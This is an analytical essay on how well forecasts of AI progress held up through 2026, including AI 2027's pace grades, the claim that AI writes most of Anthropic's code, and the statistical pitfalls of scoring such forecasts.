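In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and four co-authors published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which a fictional company's AI takes over all coding early in 2027 and far surpasses human ability by the end of that year. In November 2025 they added a note to prevent misunderstandings, saying that 2027 was the year they had thought most likely and that their medians were somewhat later. Both can be true, because a forecaster can give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think the event will probably come after 2030.

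The forecasters' own organisation, the AI Futures Project, graded the scenario's first year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). In their method, forecasters write down a detailed trajectory and later check whether events are roughly following it. If so, they estimate how fast events are moving compared with the scenario and adjust the timing of the rest to match. A "pace of progress" of 0.5 means that events are moving half as fast as the scenario predicted. For example, the scenario had the leading company worth $500 billion by June 2025, two to three months after publication. OpenAI had that valuation in October, after six months, so the pace on this item was half or less.

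The February 2026 grade depends on the averaging method. Averaging by category of prediction puts real progress at 58–66% of the scenario's pace, while the 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. AI Futures Project prefers the lower figure, rounded to 65%, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which had grown mostly as predicted but which it considers less informative about progress than measures of what AI can do. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the 21 months from publication to January 2027 would become 32, and the story's final year would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. The forecasters then moved those dates later, to mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

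OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, ahead of the $18 billion the scenario predicted. The scenario also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. Progress on the 80% time horizon was compared with two trajectories, because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. It was 1.04 times as fast as the correct trajectory from the forecasters' model and 0.66 times as fast as the published one.

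Uplift in AI research received the lowest grade. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that it reached only 17% of the prediction, and that the 65% average mostly reflected measures less directly tied to real-world ability, such as benchmark scores and data centres. Part of the shortfall comes from a starting value that was too high. The forecasters wrote the scenario before seeing METR's trial, in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, and they assumed too much uplift for early 2025. AI Futures Project's estimate for late 2025 is about what it had originally assumed for the beginning of the year.

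Most of AI 2027's descriptions of 2025 were more accurate than its numbers. It correctly predicted that AI agents would be able to order a meal but would win few regular users, and that coding agents would begin to change programmers' work. The race between companies was closer than it predicted, with the leader at most two months ahead rather than three to nine. An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found that nearly everything due by August 2025 had happened by the end of September, and called this a lag of weeks. But the scenario was only five months old at the end of August, so five months of predicted events took six months, a pace of 83%. At that pace, the scenario's events would be running several months late by 2027.

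The team graded itself again in August 2026, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), and put the pace at 70–90%. Some of the rise comes from dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss, and the computing predictions for late 2025. The team's largest error by then was on public concern about AI, which had hardly risen in the survey they used. They also found no sign that China had merged its AI companies' efforts into a national project, as it does in the scenario by mid-2026. Revenue exceeded the scenario's predictions by more than before. Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the scenario has its leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

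Two later comparisons point in opposite directions. In February, AI Futures Project calculated that, at the scenario's pace, the 80% time horizon would reach about three working weeks (120 hours) by the end of 2026. The record in May was just over three hours, and in October Todd thought it was on track to reach six hours by the end of the year. That would be a twentieth of the predicted length, although METR's test can hardly measure such long tasks. Yet on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up AI research by a factor of 1.7, which the scenario reaches five months later.

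The November conclusion rests mainly on one METR report about one company. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. A speed-up of only 1.3 times would probably eliminate the five-month lead. METR's estimate of about twice still shocked the forecasters. Less than three months earlier, using the most aggressive version of their own model, they had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

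Their dates have swung accordingly. In January 2026, *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's retelling of a Guardian article, reported that they had moved their forecast for fully autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s. In November, all of them expected AI to outperform the best human AI researchers during 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development. The measured pace changed much less, staying between 58% and 90% of the scenario's pace at every grading. A reader who had kept assuming that progress would follow the scenario at a pace about a quarter to a third slower would have had a steadier forecast.

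### Ajeya Cotra and Benjamin Todd

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, has published her predictions and her mistakes on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She answered the AI Digest survey on 13 December 2024. Her forecasts for the end of 2025 were too high on every benchmark except FrontierMath, where the top score jumped a week after she answered, when OpenAI announced o3. But she forecast combined revenue of $17 billion a year for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, little more than half of the actual figure. She had expected forecasters to usually make the opposite mistakes, underestimating benchmark scores and overestimating usefulness.

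On 14 January 2026 she forecast the longest time horizon, at a 50% success rate, that METR would report by the end of the year. The record then was 4 hours and 49 minutes. At the rate since 2019, a little under two doublings a year, it would reach slightly less than 20 hours. Progress seemed to have sped up recently, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

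A month later she called this much too conservative. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its time horizon at around 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she warns against taking that number literally, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She relied more on the individual tasks. The model had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks that would take a person over eight hours. AI agents given very precise instructions had also built a web browser and a C compiler, which take people weeks or months. She now guessed that by December, ten months away, the time horizon would exceed 100 hours if anyone could measure it.

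Her new central guess was more than twice the upper end of the range she had given in January. The IARPA tournaments showed that revising early is a good habit, but it does not make the first forecast more accurate. Her January range was too narrow for a quantity that had just gone from five hours to perhaps twelve in ten weeks.

Her revenue range for December 2026 was wider, from $60 billion to $300 billion, with a median of $110 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July, according to Todd, so the result will probably be above her median and inside her range. She did worse on mathematics. She was about 80% sure that AI would still be unable to write a paper from scratch that was good enough for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science, but by October AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

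Benjamin Todd also scored his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. His forecast was bolder than those of most experts on the same panel, but the score had reached 94% by September 2026. He also gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. Of the five forecasts he could check, three were within his intervals and two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

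Todd gives two reasons. The first is that AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he often set his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one in case the change did not last. Cotra hedged in much the same way when she moved from 20 hours to 24. Todd's second reason is that he had thought in percentage points. When a score grows exponentially, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can become a high one within a few doublings.

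### Who writes Anthropic's code?

At a Council on Foreign Relations event on 10 March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a question about jobs. He thought the world was three to six months away from the point "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code", which meant between June and September 2025 (transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). In twelve months, he said, AI might be writing essentially all of the code, although programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and how to design it.

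He did not say whose code he meant. The Information assumed he meant all code everywhere and, when the six months were over, asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the prediction. Claude gave it an F, estimating from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of code and 20–25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is poor evidence, but nobody has published figures close to 90% for the whole industry in 2025. On the website AI Forecast Ledger, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also counts the prediction as missed.

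A more charitable reading limits the claim to Anthropic. In October 2025, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether Claude wrote 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said it did on many teams, but not uniformly. Redwood Research, a safety research group that had spoken to Anthropic employees, disputed the claim even when limited to Anthropic in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025).

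Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, reports that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, said in January 2026 that he had not written any code himself for more than two months. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that he made a similar claim about the whole company. PitchBook's investors' note *Anthropic* (2026) gave a figure for AI-written code around the middle of the year. Anthropic also included one in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026).

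| Date | Who gave the figure | Share written by Claude | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Amodei | "70, 80, 90%" | Code written at Anthropic |
| October 2025 | Redwood Research | About 50% | Lines merged into shared code, whole company |
| October 2025 | Redwood Research | Probably closer to 90% than to 50% | The same, plus anything useful, such as scripts that run once |
| January 2026 | Cherny | "Pretty much 100%" | The company's code |
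| Mid-2026 | PitchBook | More than 80% | Merged production code |
| September 2026 | Anthropic's prospectus | More than 90% | Contributions to the company's code |

The share in these figures rises to 100% and then falls because the definition changed. The figures for merged code form a more sensible series: about half in October 2025, over 80% by the middle of 2026 and over 90% in September, if Anthropic's "contributions", which the prospectus doesn't define, are roughly the same thing. On that measure, the share reached 90% no more than 18 months after Amodei's prediction, and probably not much sooner. He had predicted three to six months. In October 2025, Redwood Research had guessed nine to fifteen months.

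Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in early 2026 that the prediction had come true "at least at some places", but added that it was a very weak criterion. In the interview, Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he lists a series of increasingly strong claims. AI might write 90% of the lines of code, then all of them. It might then do 90% of a software engineer's tasks from start to finish, including testing and setting up computers, and then all of today's tasks. Demand for software engineers would fall by 90% only after that. He complained that when he predicted AI would write 90% of the lines, people thought he meant that demand for engineers would fall by 90%.

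His distinction applies to the newest figures. Anthropic's prospectus says that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million within a year, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, but much besides coding speed contributed to that rise. Redwood Research had expected engineers at a company where AI wrote 90% of the code to be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of code of little value.

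### Software engineers, interns and employees

Amodei went further in January 2026, when he said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that "we might be six to twelve months away" from a model doing most, maybe all, of what software engineers do from end to end. He prefaced this with "I think" and "I don't know". The headline of Sengupta's *Anthropic CEO's chilling prediction* stated the timeline flatly, without the "might". A few weeks later Amodei gave Patel a longer estimate of one or two years for end-to-end coding.

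The deadline for the Davos forecast is January 2027. According to the prospectus, Anthropic's engineers now mostly direct and review Claude's work, so the "maybe all" part of the forecast has not come true even at the company where it should happen first. The "most" part could be judged true or false depending on whether one counts tasks, hours or lines of code.

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI declared the first goal met on time. However, the word "intern" sets no clear threshold. Two months later, the company reported that its agents completed just under half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, and people would disagree about whether that qualifies. OpenAI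 also judged the result itself, and a company can put more staff and computing power into a goal as the deadline approaches.

AI Forecast Ledger rates Altman's earlier claim that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as a miss. But AI Futures Project graded its own similar prediction, that AIs would function "more like employees" in 2025, as fairly accurate. The two graders differ in what they count as an employee.

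Predicted dates for general AI have slipped more openly. The ledger lists Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 as missed, and a table of forecasters' dates in *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) gives his new date as the end of 2026. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus recalls in *There are no heroes in commercial AI* that in August 2023 Amodei expected general AI in two to three years, a period that ended in August 2026. In March 2025 Amodei said it would take another two, three or perhaps four years for models to match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do any work done at a computer. He attached a confidence of 70 or 80% to this forecast, which few chief executives do, and which will make it possible to score the forecast in 2029.

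### The sceptics

Marcus was right about that deadline. He wrote in March 2026 that one would have to do violence to the original definition of general AI to find Amodei's 2023 claim plausible, and this was still true when the window closed. But he was wrong about mathematics. Todd reports that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted the kind of progress that AI then made, and that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". About fourteen months later, OpenAI released its solution to a Millennium Prize problem. "Pure fantasy" is not a probability, but if it means 2%, the Brier score is 0.96.

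His best-known verdict on AI 2027, quoted by Antena 3, was that it is a work of fiction. Nobody can score that verdict, because it includes no date or event and would be true even if everything in the scenario happened.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, was more specific. When Patel asked him in October 2025 what was holding AI agents back, he answered, "Actually making it work." He also put general AI about a decade away. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company, discussed his reasons in a review of AI 2027. The company had worked on the scenario's timeline forecast and had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did.

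Karpathy's remark about agents fairly described many people's experience with the tools of that autumn. By the following February, agents had built the browser and the compiler that changed Cotra's mind, and Cherny had stopped writing code by hand. A forecaster who had used the remark as a guide to 2026 would have been badly wrong within four months. His ten-year estimate cannot be checked for a long time, and the short-term record does not settle it.

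Redwood Research's doubts about the 90% claim are the best example of scepticism that proved right, because they concerned one number and one deadline. Its analyst read Amodei's words as giving a probability of about 65% that the 90% would be reached within six months, which leaves about 35% for the actual outcome, that it was not. The analyst reckoned he would have earned "a little over 1 bit" of credit against Amodei, which means he would have given that outcome slightly more than twice the probability, or over 70%. He had not published a number beforehand, so this is a reconstruction.

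General moods have been a worse guide than specific doubts. Malcolm Murray, an expert on AI risk, told the Guardian in January 2026 that many people had moved their estimates later over the past year as they noticed how uneven AI's abilities were. Ten months later, the AI 2027 team had returned to an estimate of 2027. But the writer Naam argued that November, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that AI companies' own data on real work show far less progress than the AI 2027 scenario does. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini (2025) compared readers' forecast ranges and saw overconfidence both in those who expected transformative AI and in those who did not.

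### Incentives and inside information

A high share of AI-written code supports Anthropic's value as well as its chief executive's reputation, because the company sells the product that writes its code. A trade publication cited by Infobae remarked that the 90% figure also works as advertising. The figure appeared in a document meant to sell shares, and each of the seven founders plans to sell about $250 million of stock in the offering, according to Mint. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer thezvi concludes from the prospectus that using AI to build better AI is the core of the business plan.

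Some of Anthropic's statements are still more reliable than others. A false statement in a prospectus is riskier for the company than a loose answer on stage because it can bring lawsuits. Redwood Research similarly trusts precise claims in Anthropic's official model documentation and gives little weight to Amodei's off-the-cuff remarks. The record on code fits this distinction. The spoken claims of "absolutely true" and "pretty much 100%" were higher than the company's average, and the later written figure was lower than the last spoken one.

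Other forecasters have something at stake too. The AI 2027 team wants governments and companies to slow AI development, and early dates make that case more urgent. But the team also published grades showing its scenario well behind schedule, chose the less flattering average as its headline, and lengthened its timelines during 2025. Marcus has built an audience by criticizing AI companies, which gives him a reason not to concede when a company was right.

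The reason to listen to company leaders is their inside information. In early 2025, Amodei could see how quickly his own engineers were taking up AI, long before outsiders could. But what he saw may have misled him about everyone else, since Anthropic's staff use its newest models, know them well and have a professional interest in relying on them. Insiders can also be wrong about their own company. One Anthropic employee told a conference that AI wrote 90% of the code there, but Redwood Research, after talking to others, believes this was false. Employees know their own team best, and some teams really were at 90%, which may explain the claim.

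Outsiders without such information have made the opposite mistake. The AI 2027 team's model, built on public measurements, gave almost no probability to the speed-up that METR then estimated for Anthropic. METR sells no AI models, and it gave a range for the speed-up (1.3 to 3) and said how much of the acceleration it attributed to AI. Information from inside a company is most useful when it comes from a source that doesn't sell models and includes these details.

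### Direction, date or scope?

Company leaders have usually been right about the direction of change but wrong about dates, though usually by less than their critics suggested. AI came to write most of Anthropic's code, and agents entered offices. Todd proposes a rule of thumb that what the leaders say will happen in six months happens in six to eighteen, which means multiplying the stated time by one to three. The 90% claim fits, since it took up to 18 months to come true. Applied to the Davos claim of six to twelve months, the rule gives a date between July 2026 and January 2029, a range too wide to be very helpful. Todd also derived the rule from claims whose outcomes he already knew, so the Davos claim will be one of its first real tests.

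The ledger's totals look much worse. Of the eleven predictions it follows, five had been settled by September 2026, and only one of those had come true, an Olympiad gold medal for AI by 2025. But the site collects the most publicized predictions, which are more likely than others to be extreme. It also counts a prediction that came true a year late as a miss, the same as one that never came true.

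Errors of scope, where a forecast combines a narrow claim with a broader one, are the hardest to see. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger graded this by the number of radiologists in the United States, which grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. That growth refutes his advice but doesn't settle his technical claim that software would read scans better than radiologists. Amodei's remark about code also combined a claim about what a model can produce with one about what happens to the people who used to produce it. The narrow claim tends to come true first, at the speaker's own company, and the speaker then announces success before the broad claim has come true elsewhere.

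In revenue and mathematics, some forecasts that seemed extreme proved too low or roughly right, contrary to the view that companies exaggerate and critics are more realistic. AI 2027, which many readers considered an extreme scenario, had the leading company earning little more than half of what Anthropic earned in September 2026. In mathematics, Schmidt was one of the few public figures to predict anything like what happened, though his forecast sounded like hype at the time.

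## Why is it hard to score these forecasts?

People who grade a forecast can disagree even when they know what happened, as they did over whether AI agents became "more like employees" in 2025. Written resolution criteria prevent some of these disputes. The AI Digest survey for 2025 had criteria for every question, but its organisers still had to make judgement calls.

### Questions that change before they resolve

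The survey's questions about risk relied on OpenAI's rating system, which OpenAI replaced in April 2025, three months after the survey closed. The new system dropped persuasion as well as radiological and nuclear threats, but kept biological and chemical ones. In May, Binksmith and colleagues announced that the questions about persuasion and about these four threats would both resolve as ambiguous. But Epoch AI lists the question about the four threats as a "yes" in the final results, and adds that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 seems to meet the old definition of "high" risk.

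There are so few risk questions that leaving this one out improves the median forecasts' Brier score from 0.26, which is no better than guessing, to 0.14, which looks like skill.

The question on RE-Bench asked for the best score on the "original 7" machine-learning tasks, but the score that settled it, 1.13 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, is an average over five. The estimated maximum score ranges from 1.25 to 2.53 across tasks, so the highest possible average is between 1.54 and 2.03, depending on which two tasks are missing. Questions about the best AI system also usually resolve to the best system that was tested, and Epoch AI thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better on RE-Bench if somebody had tested them.

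Epoch AI first published a result of 66.3% for OSWorld, the benchmark of simple computer tasks, and later changed it to 72.6%. The correction doubled the error of the median forecast, which was 60%. It would also have changed the answer to whether AI would match people on this test from no to yes, because computer science students had completed 72.4% of the tasks. Neither result is strictly comparable with the 24.5% at the start of the survey, because the benchmark's maintainers altered most of the tasks in July 2025 and about a tenth of the tasks use live data from the web.

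Published figures can change even when nobody runs a new test. Until 3 March 2026, METR mistakenly estimated time horizons with a different statistical method from the one it described (METR, 2026). In January, when the published figures still came from the faulty method, Ajeya Cotra made her forecast for the end of the year, but the result used to score it will come from the corrected method.

### When nobody can measure the answer

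Cotra's forecast is even harder to score because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Her median was 24 hours, and more than three quarters of her probability was in or near that unreliable range. If the best model's time horizon in December is above 16 hours, nobody will be able to tell whether 24 hours was a better forecast than the 100 hours she guessed a month later.

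Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often reach saturation within two years of release. On the exam questions of MMLU, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and many later models have scored in the high 80s. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November update from METR, reports the same problem with tests of the skills used in AI research.

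Saturation can also distort a forecaster's record. If organisers cancel every question whose benchmark has saturated, they mostly cancel questions on which progress was fast. The remaining questions will make forecasters look less surprised than they were.

The public can't test some systems because companies haven't released them. Anthropic reported in its documentation for Haiku 5.5 that its progress had sped up by a factor of 1.7. METR, which had access to internal data, arrived at 1.9. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not yet released. The newsletter writer thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace, but that this argument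 fails when the internal models are included.

A question about how fast AI is improving can have one answer for released models and another for internal ones, and outsiders can check only the first. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. A forecaster who wants to be scored on the internal models therefore has to trust METR's report of the result.

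### When seven points is a bigger miss than twenty

Even when nobody disputes the result, the size of a forecast's error depends on the scale used to measure it. In percentage points, the survey's median forecast missed by almost three times as much on Cybench (20 points too low) as on SWE-bench Verified (7 points too high). But the same difference in points can represent very different changes in performance. A model that improves from 50% to 52% eliminates only 4% of its failures, while one that improves from 97% to 99% eliminates two thirds of them.

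Log-odds allow for this. They are the natural logarithm of the odds, the ratio of solved to unsolved tasks:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

On the log-odds scale, the step from 50% to 52% is 0.08 and the step from 97% to 99% is 1.12. The table gives the survey's numbers with their log-odds in brackets.

| | SWE-bench Verified | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| Score at the start | 71.7% (0.93) | 35% (−0.62) |
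| Median forecast | 88% (1.99) | 62% (0.49) |
| Outcome | 80.9% (1.44) | 82% (1.52) |
| Expected gain in log-odds | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| Actual gain in log-odds | 0.51 | 2.14 |
| Actual gain / expected gain | 0.48 | 1.93 |

The forecasters had expected almost the same amount of progress on both benchmarks, which is hard to see from gains of 16 and 27 points. Progress then ran at about half the expected speed on one and about twice the expected speed on the other. As factors, the two errors are about the same size. (On OSWorld progress was 1.4 times as fast as expected, and on FrontierMath almost exactly as fast.)

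Errors can also be measured in months, as the AI Futures Project did when it graded AI 2027 by its pace. Suppose that log-odds rise steadily and that the survey's forecasts looked twelve months ahead. Cybench scores would then have passed the forecast 62% after about six months, half a year early. At their 2025 pace, SWE-bench Verified scores would have taken about 25 months to reach the forecast 88%, which is 13 months late. Measured in months, the seven-point miss on SWE-bench Verified is larger than the miss on Cybench. A one-year forecast can be at most a year early but any amount late, so this scale penalizes overestimates of progress more heavily.

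These conversions are inexact because they depend on starting scores, and the survey's starting scores were unreliable. Binksmith and colleagues later excluded the 71.7% score on SWE-bench Verified because OpenAI's o3 had been allowed five attempts at each task. They also learned that a US government institute had already measured 45% on Cybench, ten points above the figure they had given respondents. With starting scores of 55% on SWE-bench Verified and 45% on Cybench, progress was 0.7 times as fast as the forecasts implied on the first benchmark and 2.5 times as fast on the second.

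Measuring progress in log-odds also assumes that every task can be solved. Epoch AI cites analyses suggesting that 5 to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are faulty. If no model can solve those, the highest possible score is 90 to 95%, and the forecast of 88% was close to it. Progress from 71.7%, measured in log-odds relative to that lower maximum, would then be only 34 to 44% of what the forecasters expected.

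Time horizons have a similar problem. Forecasters usually treat each doubling as an equal step. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the time horizons of 26 AI systems from 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human working time adds the same difficulty for AI. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. The tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than the next one, from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A forecast that is wrong by one doubling is thus a smaller error in the first range than in the second.

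### One model can settle twenty questions

When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, the best reported scores on FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified both jumped. On OpenAI's own hacking test, o3 scored 58%, up from 23% for the company's previous model. Anyone who had forecast little progress that winter was wrong on all three tests because of one model.

Statisticians describe the effect of such dependence with an effective sample size. If each pair of n results has a correlation of r, the average of those results is as uncertain as an average of this many independent ones:

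effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Twenty questions with a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as two independent questions (20 / 10.5 ≈ 1.9). Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation, and that limit is 2 here.

The relevant correlation, r, is between forecasting errors, and its value for AI questions is uncertain. In 2025 the errors on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench had opposite signs, which suggests that r is well below 1. But even a small correlation makes miscalibration hard to detect. If events that a forecaster gives a 70% chance happen only 60% of the time, it takes about 84 independent questions for that gap to reach two standard errors. If r is 0.05, no number of questions from the same year can provide more information than 20 independent ones.

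One surprising year cannot show that a forecaster is miscalibrated. Suppose a forecaster thinks one year in five brings a breakthrough. Each of twenty events on her list has an 80% chance of happening in a breakthrough year and a 5% chance in an ordinary year. She doesn't know which kind of year is coming, so she gives each event 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 5% = 20%.

In a breakthrough year, about sixteen of the twenty events happen. A critic who treats the events as independent will calculate that, if the 20% forecasts were right, the chance of at least sixteen happening was about one in 70 million. In an ordinary year only one event happens, and the critic will think the forecaster expects too much of AI. If breakthroughs do come one year in five, she is perfectly calibrated, but it will take many years of forecasts for the share of events that happen to settle near 20%.

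The jump on MATH in 2022 is therefore weaker evidence against that year's forecasters than it looks. A run of years in which benchmark scores mostly beat the forecasts is stronger evidence. Comparing two forecasters on the same questions has the same problem, because in a fast year the one who expected more progress scores better on nearly all of them.

### Hits and misses without probabilities

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has one of the longest public records of short-term AI forecasts. Each year it makes about ten predictions for the next twelve months, then grades them in the following edition. It counts 33 of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly right ones.

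Neither figure measures calibration, because the predictions came without probabilities. If each was meant as a 50% chance, 48% is almost perfect and the Brier score is 0.25. If each was meant as an 80% chance, the predictions were badly overconfident and the score is 0.35.

The hit rate doesn't measure skill either, because the predictions were published without a baseline. The State of AI Report fairly argues that a coin flip is the wrong comparison, since most of its predictions are about unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular takeover. A 48% hit rate would be excellent for events that a simple baseline gives a 15% chance. But one of the hits, that challengers would fail to make a dent in Nvidia's market position, was a forecast of no change.

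Partial credit makes the record even harder to interpret. The forecasters give it when, for instance, the predicted event happened on a smaller scale or a different company did what they had predicted. They graded their ten predictions from the 2025 edition as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. That is a 20% success rate if partial hits count as misses, or 45% if each counts as half a hit. They admit that readers should be suspicious of partial hits because they are grading their own work, and they publish a reason for each verdict.

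Many of the misses were predictions that came true later than forecast. In 2018 the forecasters predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. If they had given a probability for each of the next five years, they could have earned some credit for the direction and lost some for the date.

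### An answer to a different question

A forecast given as a percentage isn't always a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute gave its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress up to the end of 2030. It asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each description, in December 2030, as the best match for what had happened. On average, they predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress. In its first report on the panel, the institute presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. It corrected the text in November 2025 after readers pointed out the mistake.

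An expert's forecast of the panel's choice can differ widely from the chance she gives rapid progress. Suppose an expert expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% to choose it otherwise. If she gives rapid progress a 23% chance, her best answer is 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 35%. If she answers 23%, she must think rapid progress has only about a 5% chance. The published average could reflect either belief, depending on how much the experts trust one another's judgement.

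It is also unclear how many panellists answered the question as written. The text ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the three scenarios, and at least one superforecaster later said he had misread it.

The institute chose the odd wording so that the forecasts could be scored. People in 2030 may well disagree about whether progress was rapid, but a vote has a definite result. A survey could ask each expert for both her own probability of rapid progress and her forecast of the vote. Only the forecast of the vote would be scored, but readers would also know what she believes.

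### Who picks the questions, and which forecasts people remember

Epoch AI describes the AI Digest survey as tracking something like the worldview of AI 2027, in which AI speeds up AI research and dangerous abilities follow. About half the questions were on benchmarks related to AI research, and the median forecasts for these were mostly good. Only one question was on revenue, and its median forecast was barely half the actual figure. If the organisers had asked five questions about revenue and one about benchmarks, the same people would have looked like poor forecasters.

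The people who run a survey may also have an interest in the result. Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, decided how the 2025 questions resolved and which scoring method to use, so he kept his own leaderboard entry anonymous. Three of his colleagues took part under their own names and finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Nothing suggests that he favoured them, but their places depended partly on decisions such as counting five RE-Bench tasks as seven.

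Outside organised surveys, whether people hear about a forecast often depends on how it turned out. If a thousand people each guess the results of ten coin flips, one of them will probably get all ten right, and that person will gain a reputation as a good forecaster. Eric Schmidt's forecast about mathematics became a good story because it came true, and similar forecasts by other people that didn't come true are harder to find.

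Some lists do include failed forecasts. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a social media user's forecast that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult academic questions, by the end of 2025. The highest score it reports is 37.2%, by Gemini 3 Pro. If a model had reached 75%, people might now cite the forecast as proof of foresight.

### What a scorable question needs

The RE-Bench question shows how much detail is useful. Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved*, a play-money market on the same outcome, gives the question's full rules. An AI system could make many attempts and keep the best one, because people who took the test could also see their scores as they worked. But its computing could not cost more than paying a person to do the task equally well. The organisers could also adjust or reject a score if the model had trained on the answers,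 but none of these rules covered a result from five tasks.

For 2026 the organisers planned for changes in the measurements. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* will be decided by new results if METR releases a clear successor to its set of tasks, with comparable difficulty at each length. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* concerns a single score that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. The latest official scores count even if Epoch AI has revised its method, but if they no longer mean the same thing, the person resolving the question may adjust them or declare the question ambiguous. That discretion can keep a question from becoming worthless, but it makes the choice of that person more important, and it should be someone whose colleagues aren't competing.

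A forecaster could apply these lessons to a question such as "What is the longest 80% time horizon that METR will have published by 30 June 2027 for a model that the public can use?" This question specifies a source, a date and which systems count. A model's 80% time horizon is always shorter than its 50% one, so it will take longer to reach the 16 hours at which METR's measurements become unreliable. The question still needs a rule in case METR changes its tasks or stops testing, and a cutoff date for corrections.

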